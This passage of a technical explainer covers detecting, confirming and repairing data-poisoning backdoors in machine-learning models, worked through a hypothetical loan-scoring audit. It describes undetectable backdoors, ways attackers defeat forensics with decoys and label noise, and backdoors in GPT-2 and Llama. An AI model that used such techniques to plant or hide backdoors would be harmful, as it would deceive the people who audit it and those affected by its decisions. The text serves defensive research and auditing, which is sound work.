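All of these attacks need a dishonest trainer, or a publisher who can edit the weights. A broker who supplies loan files can't build a signature checker into the model or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable by their definition, because filters such as spectral signatures can pick up its traces. The proofs are therefore no reason to stop looking for poisoned files, although those filters often miss them.

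The signature and cosine backdoors also need an altered input. If a backdoor makes a model refuse the applicant's unaltered file, an auditor who submits that file will see the refusal but may be unable to find out whether a backdoor caused it.

### Defences that don't need detection

Verified training, described earlier, can rule out some of these backdoors, but only if it covers the random numbers as well as the data and the program. Otherwise, a trainer who used the cosine backdoor could still prove that every later step was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. This works best when the customer specifies the training method and buys only computing power. It is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

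Another option is to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it first. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. This can mask the small changes that activate a backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes. Smoothing fails completely if the attacker has targeted one applicant and also corrupted the answers for every similar file, because the average is then wrong too.

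*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids inputs near the applicant's file and estimates her correct score from the model's scores for unrelated inputs. An accurate model must get most of these right, even if it gets hers wrong. Suppose the true repayment score follows a straight-line rule. The defender picks two random points on a line through the applicant's file, four and five units away on the same side, and the model scores them 0.50 and 0.55. The score rises by 0.05 per unit, so hers should be 0.50 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.30, whatever score the model gives her directly. Repeating this with many pairs and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted answers.

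However, small errors grow quickly. If the two scores had been 0.49 and 0.56, the result would have been 0.21 instead of 0.30. The basic method of Goldwasser and colleagues can guarantee a score to within 0.1 for a file with 20 inputs only if the model's other answers are within 0.00025 of the straight-line rule almost everywhere. Their improved version needs less precision but assumes that errors in the real outcomes are random.

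The basic proof also assumes that applicants are spread evenly over the range of possible files and that the true rule is close to a straight line. Versions exist for some other simple rules, but real loan data is unlikely to satisfy such conditions.

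## Confirming an attack and repairing the model

Suppose the lender hands over its training files, and tracing the refusal leads the auditor to six files from the three doubtful brokers. Influence scores are only estimates, so the auditor has to remove the six files, retrain the model and see whether it approves the applicant.

### The retraining experiment

One retraining isn't enough, because the same files can lead to approval with one random seed and refusal with another. If the lender's method approves her in half of all runs, a single run without the six files has a 50% chance of approving her even if those files had no effect.

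*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of one run as a sum:

output of one run = average output over all seeds + noise

The auditor wants to know whether removing the files changes the average result across training runs, but each run is noisy. Testing ten similar applicants on one retrained model doesn't solve this, because the noise in results from the same run is correlated.

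Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect of removing one record. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without individual pictures, using ten different sets of starting weights. They then calculated p-values, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if removing the picture had no effect. The average was 0.69, far above the usual limit of 0.05. A few training pictures had a consistent effect on the prediction for a particular test picture. Poisoned records are more likely to have such an effect because the attacker chose them to change one prediction.

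The auditor therefore trains 60 models:

| Training files | Runs | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Without the six suspected files | 20 | 19 |
| Without six random files | 20 | 3 |

Using the same 20 seeds in each group removes some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind on a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one record, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and record order.

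The 20 runs on all the files show that the refusal wasn't a fluke of one training run. If 18 of them had approved the applicant, the lender's model would be unusual, perhaps only because of its seed. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that averages over many runs describe how a newly trained model would behave, not how one particular model would have turned out with different data. If the lender can repeat its original training run exactly, the auditor should also repeat that run without the six files.

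The random removals check whether losing any six files would have changed the decision. The auditor should draw a new six for each run so that the result doesn't depend on one odd draw. A stricter comparison would remove six files that resemble the suspected ones and have the same outcomes. If all the suspected files are defaults by people like the applicant, removing any six such defaults might make approval more likely.

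The 40 runs with files removed produced 22 approvals. If it made no difference which files the auditor removed, at least 19 of those approvals would fall in the suspects' group by chance only about once in five million experiments. This is strong evidence that the choice of files mattered, even if the auditor had already tried hundreds of other groups, although the audit report should say how many groups were tried.

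If the approvals had stayed at two or three, the files could still be poisoned, because other poisoned files might be enough to cause the refusal without them. The auditor should therefore remove all the suspect files together with any near-copies. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records did not remove the effect.

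### Cause and intent

The experiment shows that the six files caused the lender's training method to produce a model that refused the applicant, but not that anyone intended this. A broker could have invented the files to get her refused, or a fault in the payment system could have recorded six repaid loans as defaults. If the applicant fishes for a living, the files could also belong to six other people who fish and really did default after a bad season.

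The auditor can check the outcomes against bank statements and find out whether the borrowers exist. The auditor can also run other applicants through the 60 models. A general pattern about people who fish should affect many applicants, while a targeted attack should affect this one and few others. But if the files describe real loans with correct outcomes, they can't show whether there was an attack, because a clean-label attacker could have picked them deliberately. Evidence of intent would then have to come from other sources, such as messages between the people involved or records showing that one person opened several broker accounts shortly before the application.

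Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) warn in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker might also try to frame an innocent supplier. They recommend reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone makes a lasting decision about blame.

The applicant may not need to prove intent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people may be able to contest a decision if the training data behind it is noisy or of poor quality. If the payment system was at fault, the lender should correct the outcomes and reconsider her case. If the six defaults were genuine, the refusal may be defensible, but a loan officer should ask whether six cases are enough to judge her by.

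### Removing records in groups

Removal tests can also find suspects. Shan and colleagues start from one known wrong outcome and rule out innocent records in groups:

1. For each training record, they calculate how the final layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget it. "Forgetting" here means giving every possible answer the same probability.
2. They divide the records into two clusters according to these changes.
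3. They fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the other records.
4. They measure the copy's loss on the wrong outcome. If the loss hasn't risen, the model didn't need that cluster to make the mistake, so they set the cluster aside as innocent.
5. They repeat the process on the remaining records until they can't rule out any more.

In one test with the Bullseye Polytope attack, the loss on the wrong outcome was 0.61. Unlearning a clean cluster of training data lowered it to 0.39, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 8.81.

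Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 wrong outcomes for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the records they blamed were poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the figures were 99.7% and 96.8%, compared with 49.3% and 53.9% for the nearest-neighbour filter. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

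They also tested the method on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets, and it never classified one as poisoning. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The hypothetical lender's model makes about 50,000 mistakes per million applicants, so checking them all at that rate would produce about 300 false alarms for one real attack. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a complaint that is already suspicious than to searching through every error.

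An attacker who knows about the method can add decoy records between the poisoned and clean clusters. In one test, the share of blamed records that were actually poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1% with decoys, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%. All these attacks used groups of poisoned records, and a single poisoned record might not form its own cluster.

### Tracing an attack to one of several data owners

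Cryptographic protocols let several lenders train a model together without showing one another their files, but then nobody can read the files to look for poison. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) look for the responsible data owner instead of the individual records. They calculate a GAS score for every record, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, and average each owner's highest scores, usually the top 32. They accuse an owner whose average is above a threshold, set so that ordinary errors would lead to false accusations only 0.1% of the time.

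The table shows the share of malicious owners they caught in tests on CIFAR-10 with ten owners.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation poisoning | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Gradient matching | 50.0% | 0% |

At most 0.1% of innocent owners were wrongly flagged in these tests. Detection was worst for the clean-label attacks, and spreading the poison over four owners made it harder to find. However, the owner with the highest score in the gradient-matching tests was always malicious. Some owner has the highest score even without an attack, so the ranking can only suggest whose data to leave out in a retraining experiment.

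UTrace would need adjusting for the lender's brokers, because a broker with 40 files could hide one poisoned file among the 31 innocent ones in the average.

Rose and colleagues also found a weakness in methods that make a model forget one owner's data and then check whether the wrong outcome changes. When the attacker added random label errors to the poisoned records, one such method caught a single malicious owner only 22% of the time, down from 100%. UTrace still caught the owner 99.5% of the time. Rose and colleagues argue that *Poison Forensics* relies on a similar approximation of forgetting, which attackers could exploit. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate method for finding malicious participants in federated learning.

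### Repairing the damage

The quickest remedy is to override the decision. A loan officer can decide the applicant's case by hand on the day she complains, without waiting for the experiment. But this leaves the model and its training files unchanged, so it doesn't help other targets, and the next model the lender trains on those files may reject her application again.

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned files is the most reliable way to repair the model, provided that the starting weights are clean and the auditor has found enough of the files. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can put a backdoor into the new model. Retraining will also change decisions about other people, perhaps 50,000 in a million by the earlier rule of thumb, so the lender should review those cases before it switches models.

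Deleting records can itself set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds two sets of records that together have little effect, then asks the model's owner to delete one set. Retraining without that set makes the model misclassify the target. The lender should therefore check how deleting the requested records changes individual decisions, especially if the person who made the request also supplied other data.

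Further training on clean data takes less computation, but it may not remove the attack. In the earlier example with two features, every clean record has a zero in the second position, so the gradient for the second weight is also zero. That weight stays at −2 however long the lender trains on clean records, and the model still refuses the target, unless the training program also shrinks weights that the data doesn't support.

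In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same problem in experiments with simple models. Poisoned records moved the weights further than random clean records did, and in directions that clean training hardly affected. They mainly studied approximate unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen records without full retraining. They gave eight methods a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original computing budget. The attacks included gradient matching on an image classifier and a backdoor in GPT-2. None of the methods consistently did as well as retraining.

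One of the eight methods, further training on clean data, raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7% after an indiscriminate attack, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. It usually failed against targeted poisoning, even though accuracy stayed high. A lender that checked only accuracy could easily conclude that the repair had worked. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned records helped against the targeted attack on the image classifier, but not against the one on GPT-2.

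Later results are mixed. Li and colleagues used Delta-Influence to choose which records to remove and found that further training on the remaining data worked about as well as full retraining. Two other methods, SCRUB and SSD, removed the attacks but lowered accuracy, because many of the flagged records were clean. The tests differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why further training did better here than in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments.

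SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the records it is meant to remove. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated records were known, a case in which retraining can fail. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, found that their success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour.

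After any repair, the lender should test the target's case again. For a backdoor, the test should include the trigger if it is known.

### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a credit-scoring model 60 times may take minutes, but pretraining a large language model 60 times to settle one complaint is impractical. If the suspected records are in the fine-tuning data, the auditor can repeat just the fine-tuning. If they are in the pretraining data, the auditor can start from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them and continue training with and without them. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that if the auditor starts from the finished model instead, the result may reflect the extra training rather than the records' removal.

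The auditor could also run the experiment on a smaller model, but a negative result would be weak evidence. Hu and colleagues used pretraining data to plant a backdoor that survived clean post-training, and it worked far more often in their largest model than in their smallest.

An auditor can also estimate the result from one training run. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines a group of records as influential if models trained with it are easy to tell from models trained without it. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The paper's shortcut compares batches of records with and without the group at each update, and measures how closely each batch's gradient matches the target's. The paper reports that this method reliably found poisoned records meant to change the opinions of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Because the result is still an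 estimate, an auditor who hasn't run a removal test should describe the cause as suspected and have a person decide the case.

### What to keep for a later challenge

Hashes alone are not enough to repeat training. For as long as somebody can challenge a decision, the lender should keep:

- the application exactly as the model received it, with the model's output and the weights it used
- the training files, with each file's supplier and a log of deletions
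- the training program, its settings, the random seeds, the software versions and the starting weights
- checkpoints from throughout training, including one from before each new supplier's data came in.

Privacy law may require the lender to delete some files. Rose and colleagues' method allows for this by storing a compressed gradient for each record at selected checkpoints. It multiplies the gradient by a grid of random numbers, G, which produces a much shorter list. For any two gradients u and v,

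average of (Gu)·(Gv) = u·v

where the average is over random choices of G. An auditor can therefore estimate influence scores after the files have gone, but can't retrain the model on the deleted files. The checkpoints may also miss the point at which the model learned the attack, since the lender has to choose them before anyone knows about it.
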